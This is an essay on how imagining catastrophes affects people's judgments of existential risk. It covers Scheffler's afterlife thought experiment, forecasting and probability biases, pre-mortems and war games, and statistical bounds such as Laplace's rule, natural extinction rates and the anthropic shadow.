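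The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that people can discover how much humanity's survival matters to them just by imagining its end. In his lectures *The Afterlife* (2012), later published in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks his audience to suppose that they will live a normal life span but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thinks most people would be deeply dismayed, even though the asteroid would never harm them.

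Scheffler expects many activities to lose their point. A scientist looking for a cancer cure may not mind that the cure will come only after her own death, but she would probably lose her motivation if everybody else were about to die too. The same goes for political reform, new buildings and perhaps novels, since there would soon be nobody to benefit from them.

Part of the dismay would come from knowing that one's friends and children would die violently, so Scheffler also considers the world of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which humans have become infertile. Nobody dies early, but humanity will be gone when the last people grow old and die. He thinks apathy and despair would still spread. Everyone now alive will die anyway, and world leaders don't treat that as a crisis. James's world differs only in that nobody new will be born. Scheffler concludes that, in some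 respects, the arrival of people we will never know matters more to us than our own survival.

He considers the reply that people would only be worried about having nobody to look after them in old age. If that were the whole explanation, good robot nurses would make the end of humanity as easy to accept as one's own death, and he does not believe that.

Scheffler admits that guesses about how people would react to such events are unreliable and impossible to verify. He relies on what "we" would feel, but not everyone shares that reaction. Most of the people Schubert and colleagues surveyed did not find extinction uniquely bad, even when it resulted from sterility. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling*, argues that a good deal of value and meaning might survive both scenarios. Scheffler himself accepts that relief from severe pain would matter as much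 as ever, and that friendship would still be important. Even his best example is weaker in the infertile world than he suggests, because a cancer cure found within ten years would help the last generation for decades.

Part of Scheffler's case, though, rests on a judgement people can make before any disaster, without predicting how they would feel. Suppose people who had lost interest in their work because humanity was ending could take a drug that made them falsely believe humanity would survive. Scheffler thinks they would consider this a much worse remedy than saving humanity. If so, they want later generations to exist, not just to feel confident that they will.

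Dupuy reaches a similar conclusion, although he doubts that anyone can take a genuinely personal interest in the happiness of people who don't yet exist. He thinks the future gives meaning to everything people do now. He repeats a joke in which an astronomer tells an audience that the Sun will burn up the Earth in six billion years. "Thank God," says a listener, "I thought you said six million." The relief is absurd because both numbers feel like forever. This limits what Scheffler's method can reveal. Imagining that the world ends thirty days after one's death may show that people need *some* future, but it can't show how much more they would lose if humanity died out in six million years rather than six billion.

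### Would people get used to it?

Scheffler may also overestimate how badly people would take the news. In a 1998 study of affective forecasting (predicting one's own future feelings), the psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson and three colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be after their university decided whether to give them a permanent post. The professors expected a refusal to make them much less happy for several years. But people who had been refused in the past were about as happy as those who had got the post.

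Gilbert and Wilson give two reasons for this error. People who imagine a bad event tend to forget everything else that will be going on in their lives, and they underestimate how well they will make the best of things. Other psychologists dispute the size of the error. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that it comes partly from how the questions are asked, because people predict how they will feel *about the event* but later report how they feel in general. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Americans predicted very accurately how they would feel about them one, two and seven years later, although they could draw on what they already felt.

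Anders worried that people imagine too little, whereas Gilbert and Wilson find that they often overestimate their future distress. Both can be right, because people may exaggerate how long a misfortune will make them miserable yet hardly respond to the difference between a thousand deaths and a million. If so, the last generation might be more cheerful than Scheffler expects, and people today might still be far from appreciating how bad extinction would be.

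Adaptation is poor evidence of how bad extinction would be, because a person's mood is a poor measure of what they have lost. In a footnote, Scheffler discusses the philosopher Dan Moller, who considered research showing that people recover surprisingly well from the death of a spouse. Moller thought that people who recover so quickly are failing to register what their spouse was worth, and that they have reason to regret it. A widow's happiness two years later doesn't show that her husband's death was a minor event, and it certainly wasn't minor for him.

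People also need opportunities and relationships to help them recover. A professor who doesn't get a permanent post can look for another job, and a widow may have children and friends. A collapse would take away much of this support, so we can learn little about recovering from one by studying ordinary misfortunes. Studies of survivors also leave out the people a disaster affected worst, those it killed, and extinction would kill everyone.

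### A duty to imagine

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Hans Jonas argues that because technology can now affect people far into the future, we have a duty to imagine the distant harm it could do, however poorly we imagine it, and to summon up a feeling appropriate to that harm. He knew that people naturally fear for themselves and those close to them, but that the fate of someone born centuries from now will move them only if they deliberately let it. Anders put it more bluntly in a passage from The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024), telling his readers to "have the courage to be afraid" and to force themselves to feel as much fear as the danger deserved.

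Philosophers commonly hold that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If Slovic is right about numbness, nobody can feel a hundred million times as strongly about a hundred million deaths as about one, so Anders's demand is impossible to meet. Meeting it would be a bad idea even if it were possible, because anyone who did would probably be too distressed to do anything useful.

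But people often have duties concerning feelings they can't produce at will. Kant didn't think anyone could feel sympathy on command, but he thought people should not avoid sickrooms and debtors' prisons, because they might learn sympathy there. We can understand Jonas's duty the same way, as a duty to do things that make an appropriate feeling more likely. Anders went to Hiroshima in 1958 and talked to survivors. Anyone can read their testimony, and the experiment with photographs suggests that seeing victims as individuals may help. This works less well for future generations, who can't be photographed.

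People can also compare harms whose scale they can't feel. Slovic describes experiments by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov in which people who saw only a group of eight sick children gave less towards their treatment than people who saw only one of the children gave towards that child's. But when people had to choose between giving to one child and giving to the other seven, 69% chose the seven. The first result may not be reliable, given the results of similar experiments, but making the choice in the second takes no unusual imagination. Most people could fulfil a duty to compare a possible extinction with other disasters and ask which is worse.

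Slovic doesn't want to rely on feelings. He thinks societies should reason about what they owe to the victims of mass murder and then commit themselves through laws and institutions, though he admits that the Genocide Convention of 1948, which was supposed to do this, has not been effective. By 28 April 1994, three weeks of massacres in Rwanda had killed 200,000 people, and Oxfam said that day that they amounted to genocide. The next day the UN Secretary-General asked for a significant force, and the UN commander in Rwanda thought 5,500 extra troops could have saved tens of thousands of lives if they had come promptly. Those reinforcements were only just arriving in mid-July, when 800,000 people were dead. Governments had political reasons for staying out, and a better imagination might not have changed their minds. But knowing that the killing was happening, and roughly how many people were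 dying, wasn't enough to make them act.

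## Does imagining a catastrophe in detail help people foresee it?

On 7 December 1941 Japanese aircraft made a surprise attack on the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, although American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes. Wohlstetter (1962), in *Pearl Harbor*, examined how a country with so many warnings could be so unprepared. Thomas Schelling, in a foreword quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), thought the American government had been unusually alert but had expected the wrong move. He blamed "a tendency in our planning to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable." A possibility that planners haven't seriously considered looks strange to them, so they think it improbable and see no need to consider it.

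Americans had already imagined the attack on Pearl Harbor, so imagining more is not an obvious cure for what Schelling called a "poverty of expectations". In a naval exercise in February 1932, Admiral Harry Yarnell's carriers surprised Pearl Harbor with a mock air raid early on a Sunday morning. In January 1941 the Navy Secretary, Frank Knox, wrote that a war with Japan could easily begin with a surprise attack there. Hindsight makes these warnings look clearer than they were. In a later paper that SKMurphy also quotes, Wohlstetter pointed out that people forget the confusing and irrelevant signals first, so the true ones stand out. Still, the idea of such an attack was available beforehand. Similarly, Tom Clancy ended his 1994 novel *Debt of Honor* with an airliner being deliberately crashed into a government building, seven years before the attacks of 11 September.

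Imagining an event adds it to the possibilities somebody considers, but other people may still think it very unlikely. Psychologists have tested how imagining an event affects how likely people think it is.

### Easy and hard to picture

Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory was more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record.

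Some students also had to explain the outcome they had imagined, and this made no difference. Carroll took this result as evidence for the availability heuristic, since picturing an event seemed to be enough to make people think it more likely, even if they didn't work out what might cause it. The students had learned nothing new about either candidate, so imagining made some forecasts better and others worse, depending on which winner the experimenter had assigned.

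Imagining an event can also change behaviour. In a 1982 study, homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when a company later offered it to them.

Trying to imagine an event that is hard to picture may make it seem less likely. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012; first published in 1985) describes an experiment in which students read about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on their campus. Some read about familiar symptoms, such as low energy, muscle aches and headaches, and others about vague or internal ones, such as disorientation and an inflamed liver. Students who imagined having the familiar symptoms thought the disease more likely, while those who tried to imagine the obscure ones thought it less likely.

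If this result applies to larger dangers, asking people to imagine human extinction could backfire. People who can't picture it clearly may take the difficulty as a sign that it won't happen. But these were small experiments on American students, about matters such as elections and minor illnesses, so they deserve little weight until researchers repeat them with imagined catastrophes.

The wording of a probability can also make examples easier to imagine. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* describes two experiments in which mock jurors considered a defendant's claim that a DNA match was a coincidence. They took the claim more seriously when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would match. For example, a coincidence sounds more plausible if the profile is said to match about five people in a city of 500,000 than if it is said to match one person in 100,000, though the rate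 is the same.

Imagination seems to work better with accurate figures. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes research at Duke University during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants imagined a situation in which they might spread or catch the virus, then estimated the risk where they lived and learned the correct figure. Those whose estimates were least accurate changed their minds most, and imagining the situation first strengthened this correction. The method requires a known risk figure, which nobody has for an existential catastrophe.

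### The causes left off the list

To be systematic, planners often draw a fault tree, a diagram that divides the ways a system could fail into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave people a tree of reasons why a car might not start. Its branches were the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine faults, vandalism and, last, "all other problems". People who saw the whole tree assigned 7.8% of failures to the last branch.

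Another group saw a tree that left out the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. The first group had given these three causes a combined 39%. Since they now belonged under "all other problems", that branch should have risen to about 47%, but the second group gave it only 14%. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons. People may fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which causes belong in the last branch, or trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. That trust would be quite reasonable for a good mechanic's diagram, but much less so for a list of threats to humanity, because nobody has enough experience of existential catastrophes to know what the list should include.

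*Fault Trees* also found that people judged a branch more important when it was split into two. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported a similar effect in 1994. One group estimated that 58% of Americans die of natural causes, while another group's separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. A survey that asked about extinction from war, pandemics and AI separately would probably get a higher total than one that asked about extinction in general, even if the respondents knew no more about the risks.

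### Why a better story is less likely

Adding a detail to a scenario can only lower its probability or leave it the same. This is the conjunction rule:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

A and B together can't be more likely than A alone, because the probability of B given A is at most 1. People often judge otherwise. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group for the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people that year, and another group for the probability of an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. The second event is a special case of the first, but its typical estimate was higher, at 3.1% compared with 2.2%. The earthquake supplied a cause, which made the flood easier to imagine.

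The errors grow with the length of the story. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) breaks down a scenario that an American government programme gave to insurers. A car bomb containing radioactive caesium-137 explodes in Atlanta on 19 September 2023, and the wind spreads the caesium to the north-east. The probabilities below are invented to show how the rule applies to the story's five parts.

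| Part of the scenario | Probability, given the parts above | Probability of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| A car bomb explodes in an American city that year | 10% | 10% |
| The city is Atlanta | 5% | 0.5% |
| The bomb contains caesium-137 | 2% | 0.01% |
| The wind blows towards the north-east | 25% | 0.0025% |
| The date is 19 September | 1 in 365 | 0.000007% |

The complete story has a probability of about 1 in 15 million. Each detail helps the insurer calculate the damage and makes the explosion easier to picture, but also makes this exact explosion less likely.

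It would be just as wrong to dismiss the danger because the story is so improbable. The story is one example of a larger class of events, and the probability of the whole class is what matters for policy. It makes no difference to a government whether the bomb goes off on 19 September or the day after. If caesium is equally likely in any city, the chance of a radioactive car bomb somewhere in the country that year is 10% × 2%, or 1 in 500.

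There may also be many routes to the same disaster. Suppose one route needs five steps, each with a 50% chance if the previous ones have happened. Its probability is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, and a sceptic could fairly call it far-fetched. But with twenty such routes, all independent, the chance that at least one led to disaster would be 1 − (1 − 0.5⁵)²⁰, or about 47%. Real routes would share causes and safeguards, so their probabilities can't simply be combined this way. The example only shows that refuting one detailed story does little to refute the general worry.

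### Imagining that the plan has failed

The psychologist Gary Klein developed the pre-mortem, in which a team about to carry out a plan imagines that the plan has already failed badly. Each member spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, then they read out their lists and improve the plan. Klein thought that people who worry about a project often keep quiet, and that the exercise makes it acceptable for them to speak up.

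Klein cited a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, and said that this "prospective hindsight" makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. Many management articles make this claim, but the study counted and classified the reasons people gave, without measuring whether they were correct. People gave more reasons, and more specific ones, when they treated the outcome as certain. Setting the event in the past made no difference once the researchers had controlled for certainty.

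This result supports Dupuy's idea that treating an event as certain changes how people think about it, but not his idea that they need to look back on a catastrophe from the future. It also doesn't show whether they would then act.

In 2010 Klein, Beth Veinott and Sterling Wiggins tested the pre-mortem itself on 178 people, who reviewed a university's plan for a flu epidemic. The pre-mortem reduced confidence in the plan more than the alternatives, which included an ordinary critique and a list of pros and cons. That is useful if people start out overconfident, as they usually do. But lower confidence doesn't demonstrate better foresight, since a pre-mortem would presumably also make people less confident in an excellent plan. It is best seen as an easy way to find possible faults, which the team can check by other means.

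### War games

Schelling observed that nobody, however imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to them. War games partly get around this by having someone else play the opponent, who may think of moves the planners wouldn't. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the American fleet in the Pacific during the Second World War, said afterward that the Naval War College had played out the war with Japan so many times that only the kamikaze attacks had surprised him.

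We should discount this evidence a little. A college that plays hundreds of different war games will have played something like whatever happens, and people don't give speeches about the games that didn't resemble later events. Pearl Harbor was arguably also a surprise.

Players can also overrule a game when they dislike the result. Japan rehearsed the 1942 Battle of Midway, in which the Americans sank four of its carriers, in a tabletop game. According to the Japanese aviator Mitsuo Fuchida, American bombers sank two Japanese carriers in the game, but Admiral Ugaki, who was presiding, reduced the number of hits so that only one sank, and later let that one return to play.

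Even an exercise that identifies a likely danger and specific weaknesses doesn't ensure that anyone prepares. From January to August 2019 the US health department ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion, in which a new flu virus spread from China and killed 586,000 Americans. Officials found that agencies didn't know who was in charge and that the country would run short of medical supplies. They had neither the time nor the money to fix these problems before COVID-19 exposed them a few months later.

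### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys Kansas City and leaves the people of nearby Lawrence dying of radiation sickness. Supporters and opponents of nuclear disarmament both expected it to change public opinion. William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University surveyed Americans just before and after the broadcast and found that opinions had hardly changed.

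The film seems to have had more effect on what people thought a nuclear war would be like. The psychologists Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak found that viewers were less optimistic about surviving one after watching it. That belief has more to do with how bad a war would be than with how likely it is. Ronald Reagan, who saw the film at Camp David some weeks before the public did, wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that the United States must have a deterrent and make sure there was never a nuclear war, which was already his policy.

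The surveys don't rule out that films can change how likely people think a catastrophe is. Newspapers and television had discussed this film for weeks, so people surveyed before the broadcast already knew roughly what it contained. Most adults had also lived with the possibility of nuclear war for decades. A film about a danger they had never considered might have changed their estimates more.

Fiction helped at least one person foresee a real weapon. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932, and the next year he realised a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. He later said he knew what this would mean because he had read Wells, and he assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Wells's many other readers still thought of the bomb as fiction, but Szilard also knew enough physics to see how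 it might work.

### An hour at Harvard

Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people in a Harvard audience before and after a book talk that presented an argument as well as a story. The respondents' average estimate of the risk from AI rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 54 stayed in the same bracket, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

People who knew less about the subject raised their estimates of the risk more. Estimates rose by an average of 12 points among those who had heard a little about it, 10 among those with moderate knowledge, and 3 among those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates and two lowered theirs, though ten people are too few to show much. All the groups had started with similar estimates, so by the end newcomers rated the risk higher than people who knew the arguments well. The survey can't show whether the newcomers were catching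 up with good arguments they hadn't met before or reacting to a vivid case before they had heard the best replies.

The 6-point figure is also less precise than it looks, because the researchers treated everyone in a bracket as if they had given its midpoint. Somebody who moved from 59% to 61% would count as a rise of 20 points. The results include only about half of the roughly 180 people present. The study had no comparison group, and nobody asked the audience again a month later.

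Confidence also rose, most of all among newcomers. Kestin and Soares see this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. They may have, but people can become more confident without becoming more accurate, and nobody knows the true probability to check their answers against. The survey therefore can't show whether the audience became better at foreseeing the danger.

### Separating the writers from the estimators

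If vivid stories reveal new dangers but distort their probabilities, one group could write the stories and another could estimate the probabilities. Carpenter and colleagues propose this for AI. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. An agency would write a detailed account of an imagined catastrophe and send it to a separate group of insurance underwriters, who would estimate how often such an event might happen and how much damage it would do. The agency would combine their estimates with data on real events, publish the result and start on the next story. Each round would move one catastrophe from the unimagined category to the imagined one.

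Suppose underwriters expect a certain kind of event to happen λ times a year and to cost ξ each time, so that the expected loss is λ × ξ per year. An analyst who doesn't speculate has only a probability π of noticing this risk, and on average underestimates the loss by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

For example, a $50 billion disaster with a 1% chance per year has an expected loss of $500 million a year. An analyst with a 20% chance of noticing the risk would, on average, leave $400 million of that out of the estimate.

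The formula is built to favour speculation, because it measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate. If the underwriters put the frequency ten times too high, the analyst who ignored the story could be closer to the truth. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the underwriters' estimates of damage, but assume in that part of the model that these errors average out to zero. Carroll's experiments suggest that errors about imagined events are biased towards whatever people have just pictured.

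They consider this danger separately, under the name "hyperanxiety". They answer that underwriters who didn't write the story can approach it sceptically and, if necessary, give it a frequency close to zero. This is sensible, since an author who has spent weeks on a scenario is probably the worst person to judge it. But the underwriters still have to read the story, and its details may sway them too. It would be safer to ask them first how often the general class of event occurs, and show them the details only when they estimate the damage.

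The insurers' exercise that inspired the proposal can't show whether imagining a catastrophe helps people foresee it, because participants mainly estimated losses, not frequencies. Engineers and doctors can calculate the damage from a radioactive bomb using known facts. Estimating the frequency is harder. By the paper's own account, no real catastrophe occurs to correct a wrong estimate, writers may keep producing scenarios that resemble familiar ones, and terrorists could learn from what they publish.

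### Possibilities nobody has conceived

*The Day After* shows burns, radiation sickness and failing farms, but not the months of darkness and cold that smoke from burning cities might cause. The first detailed study of this "nuclear winter" appeared in the journal *Science* a month after the broadcast.

In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson discuss how to reason about such gaps. In ordinary uncertainty, people know the possibilities but not which one is true. With limited awareness, they haven't thought of some possibilities, so they can't give each of those a probability. They can still know that their list of possibilities is probably incomplete, and add one catch-all entry for "something I haven't thought of", much like the last branch of the fault tree.

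According to a rule called reverse Bayesianism, someone who learns of a new possibility should lower the probabilities of the old ones in proportion, leaving their ratios unchanged. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 60% chance that human error caused an accident and a 40% chance that a faulty part did. If she then learns of a third possible cause and gives it 20%, the first two fall to 48% and 32%, still a ratio of three to two.

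Steele and Stefánsson argue that this isn't always right. In one example, you see your partner entering your best friend's house after saying she would be working late, and you suspect an affair. Then somebody mentions that they might be planning a surprise party for you. An affair now seems less likely relative to simple friendship, because a party would explain the secrecy. The new possibility changes what the old evidence means, and so it changes the ratio. The discovery of nuclear winter had a similar effect. A strategist in 1975 might have given odds of nine to one that people in distant neutral countries would survive a nuclear war. Those odds were no longer reasonable once he had learned about the smoke.

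Past experience can help set the catch-all's initial probability. Steele and Stefánsson point out that people learn to recognise the situations in which they are likely to be surprised. A surgeon doing a routine operation for the thousandth time can expect few complications she has never heard of, while the first team to test a new technology should expect many. If ten of the fifty serious failures in similar projects had causes that nobody had listed beforehand, 20% is a reasonable starting point for the catch-all in the next project.

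This is harder for existential risks, which have no such record, but past lists of threats are some help. A serious list of threats to humanity from 1925 would probably have left out nuclear winter and engineered viruses. It would probably have left out robots too, although a 1920 play by Karel Čapek had them exterminate humanity. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe in the next century from unforeseen human activities at about 1 in 30, more than he gave to nuclear war, climate change and natural pandemics combined. He didn't derive this from a formula, and it could easily be several times too high or too low. But leaving unforeseen risks off the list amounts to giving them a probability of zero, which is the mistake people made with the car.

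People also fail to imagine good developments. In 1925 nobody could have listed penicillin among the defences against disease, so a planner with a large catch-all category for new dangers should also have one for new remedies. But the remedies would have to arrive in time, and a society that had already collapsed would struggle to invent them.

A catch-all is a reason to prefer defences that work against many causes, though it can't be used to choose a specific one. Stored food, or a way to grow food without much sunlight, would help after a nuclear war, a huge volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact, and also if the sky went dark for a reason nobody has thought of yet.

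## How can anyone estimate the probability of an event that has never happened?

An event that has never happened still leaves some evidence, namely the time during which it could have happened and didn't. In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a formula for turning this evidence into a probability. According to his rule of succession, if an event has failed to occur in *n* trials, the chance that it will occur in the next one is

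1/(*n* + 2)

Laplace assumed that the event has the same chance, *p*, in every trial, and that before the first trial *p* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. We can picture each trial as drawing a random number between 0 and 1, with the event occurring if the number is below *p*. Since *p* is also equally likely to be anywhere in that range, it behaves like one more random number. After *n* trials without the event, *p* must be the smallest of *n* + 1 random numbers. The event will occur in the next trial only if the new number is smaller still, which would make it the smallest of *n* + 2. Each of the *n* + 2 numbers is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance is 1/(*n* + 2).

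No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki in August 1945. If each of the 81 years since then counts as a trial, the chance that one state will attack another with a nuclear weapon in the coming year is 1/83, or about 1.2%.

A related calculation, the "rule of three", gives an upper limit. If the annual chance is *p*, the chance of *n* quiet years in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians often reject values of *p* that would give the record less than a 5% chance of occurring, so we set (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and take logarithms. The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so the limit is

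*p* ≈ 3/*n*

For 81 years, this is 3.7% a year. If the true risk had been higher than that throughout, the world would have had less than a one in twenty chance of going 81 years without the event. The true risk may be far lower than 3.7%.

Both calculations assume that the risk is the same every year and that one year's outcome doesn't affect the next. Neither assumption is true of nuclear war. The number of nuclear-armed states has risen from one to nine, and 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, was much more dangerous than most. The estimate also depends on the starting date. If we include 1945, one year in 82 had a nuclear attack, and the general form of Laplace's rule, (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) for *s* events in *n* trials, gives 2/84, or 2.4%, about twice the estimate from a record that starts just after Nagasaki.

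A worse problem with Laplace's rule is that it gives an event a probability of one half before the first trial, when *n* is zero. That is far too high for most of the things people worry about. The rule also gives an event and a special case of it the same probability if neither has happened. The last 81 years contain no nuclear war and no human extinction through nuclear war, so each gets 1.2% for next year, though extinction would require a nuclear war and much more. The rule makes sense for somebody who knows only the count, but we know more than that about nuclear war.

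This criticism does not invalidate the rule of three, because the same upper limit can be correct for both events. But the limit is too high to be of much use for a new technology. After five years without a disaster, the exact calculation excludes only annual risks above 45%.

### Two hundred thousand years of survival

Natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes have a much longer record. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used it to limit the chance that nature will wipe out humanity in any given year. They assumed a constant extinction rate *μ*, so the chance of surviving for *t* years is

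e^(−*μt*)

This is the continuous version of (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and setting it to 0.05 gives a rate of 3/*t*, which is the rule of three again. The researchers chose two other cut-offs. The looser one excludes rates that would have given our ancestors less than a 10% chance of surviving this long, and the stricter one excludes only those that would have given them less than a one-in-a-million chance.

| Start of the record | Length | Annual risk below (10% cut-off) | Annual risk below (one-in-a-million cut-off) |
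|---|---|---|---|
| Early *Homo sapiens* fossils, Ethiopia | 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossil, Morocco | 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Even the weakest of these limits, 1 in 14,000 per year, is only about 0.7% per century. Strictly, the calculation gives the probability of our survival record at a given extinction rate. The probability of the rate itself also depends on what one believed beforehand, but believing in a rate that made our survival a one-in-a-million accident would take extraordinary evidence. The limits also cover natural causes nobody has thought of, so an incomplete list of threats is not the problem here that it is elsewhere.

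Other evidence supports the 1-in-87,000 limit. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Fossil estimates put the typical extinction rate for mammals at no more than about 1.8 per million species-years, well under the limit. The fossil record has 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or one every 30 million. The only exception is supervolcanic eruptions, which are more frequent than the limit, at about one every 17,000 years by one recent estimate. But most of them are probably too small to threaten everybody. The largest of the last two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after it.

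The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk over human history, so they are of little use for estimating the risks of new technologies. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate this with the Cuban missile crisis, during which President Kennedy put the odds of war "somewhere between one out of three and even". If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, a one-in-three chance of war meant a risk of 1 in 3,000 that year, more than four times the weakest limit on all natural risks combined. Kennedy was guessing, and the one in a thousand is an assumption, but even if both numbers were ten times too high, the risk would still exceed 1 in 870,000.

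Modern conditions can also make a natural danger worse. A disease that once would have killed a single isolated population can now spread by plane. According to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, someone who claims that a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year must believe that modern life has made such diseases at least 14 times more dangerous, and perhaps 870 times. We can't rule that out from the record, but anyone who makes the claim has to explain so large an increase.

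### Would a collapse finish us off?

For human inventions, an estimate therefore has to consider the steps between a disaster and extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki's formula multiplies the probability of a catastrophe by the chance that humanity never recovers from it, but they do not put a number on either. History offers some evidence about the chance of recovery.

The Black Death killed roughly a third to a half of all Europeans between 1347 and 1351, but Europe did not collapse. Kings went on collecting taxes and fighting wars, survivors took over empty farms, and in England wages eventually rose because labourers were scarce. The population took perhaps two centuries to regain its former size. The Black Death is the best evidence that a complex society can lose a large share of its people and keep working.

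The Black Death is weaker evidence about us. Most Europeans in 1347 lived in villages that grew their own food. The plague killed people but didn't damage fields, tools and seed or change the weather, as a nuclear war would. Today hardly anyone in a rich country knows how to farm, and those who do rely on fuel, fertiliser and spare parts from far away.

Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of societies at Cambridge, argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of several hundred societies over 5,000 years, that ordinary people often did quite well out of past collapses. They had been supporting an expensive ruling class, and when it fell they could go back to farming or herding and pay less tax. People in much of the former Roman Empire even grew taller. Kemp expects the next collapse to be harder on ordinary people, because most can no longer feed themselves and states could use nuclear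 weapons in fighting over what is left. A single economy also links almost every country, so there may be no unaffected neighbour to flee to.

Interdependence also helps. When a harvest fails in one country, others can send grain, and libraries and data centres hold copies of the same knowledge on every continent. A connected world should therefore cope better than medieval Europe with most moderate shocks, but perhaps worse with one big enough to break the connections everywhere at once. We can't estimate from Kemp's cases how big that shock would have to be, because no past society was connected in this way.

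*Extinction of the human species*, a recent review, points out that even a total collapse would lead to extinction only if any survivors were also unable to support themselves or reproduce. In 2020 the researcher Luisa Rodriguez considered disasters that killed 50%, 90% and 99.99% of people, and thought none was likely to lead directly to extinction. The worst would leave about 800,000 survivors, many more than a species needs to avoid inbreeding, and they could live on the stores of a civilisation of eight billion while they learned to farm. She reasoned from things like food stocks and the size of past populations, and her reasoning would not cover a disaster that kept killing people, such as a persistent engineered disease.

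It is harder to say whether the survivors would rebuild. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, so people would probably reinvent it even if they had forgotten it. The industrial revolution happened only once, so there is less evidence that it would happen again. Survivors would have books, scrap metal and the knowledge that electricity is possible, but the coal and oil nearest the surface would be gone. So although the human species looks very hard to wipe out, modern civilisation may well be more fragile than medieval Europe was.

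### The anthropic shadow

All these arguments start from the fact that humans survived, and only survivors can make them. This may create an observation selection effect, a distortion that arises because some events would leave nobody to observe them. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that this effect makes deadly natural events look rarer than they are.

In their example, a supervolcano has a probability *P* of erupting in a period of a million years, and humans have a probability *Q* of surviving if it does. (*Q* here means only staying alive, so it is a little different from Sienicki and Sienicki's *Q*.) Suppose that *P* is 0.5 and *Q* is 0.1, and imagine 1,000 planets like ours. On 500 of them the volcano doesn't erupt and everybody lives. On the other 500 it does, and people survive on only 50. That leaves 550 planets with somebody to study the rocks, and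 on just 50 of those will they find an eruption. In general, the proportion is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

which here is 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09. Survivors who took this frequency at face value would think an eruption had a 9% chance of happening in the next million years, when the true chance is 50%. They would be too low by a factor of 5.5. The factor grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the historical record is no guide at all to events that would certainly kill everyone. They apply the argument to asteroids, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and giant solar flares, though less to asteroids than to the others, because astronomers can count those with telescopes.

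The arithmetic correctly describes what survivors will find if *P* is 0.5, but survivors don't know *P* and must infer it from what they find. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the effect disappears once they do this properly.

We can see why by adding some safer planets. Suppose there are 100,000 dangerous planets, where *P* is 1/2 per million years, and 100,000 safer ones, where *P* is 1/11, with *Q* still at 0.1. After eleven million years, people survive on about 139 of the dangerous planets and 39,100 of the safer ones. The survivors on dangerous planets find, on average, only one eruption in their past, as Ćirković and colleagues say, but there are very few of these survivors. People find exactly one eruption on about 54 dangerous planets and 3,855 safer ones. Anybody who finds one eruption in eleven million years should therefore bet, at odds of about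 70 to 1, that they live on a safer planet, where the true rate is the one they observed.

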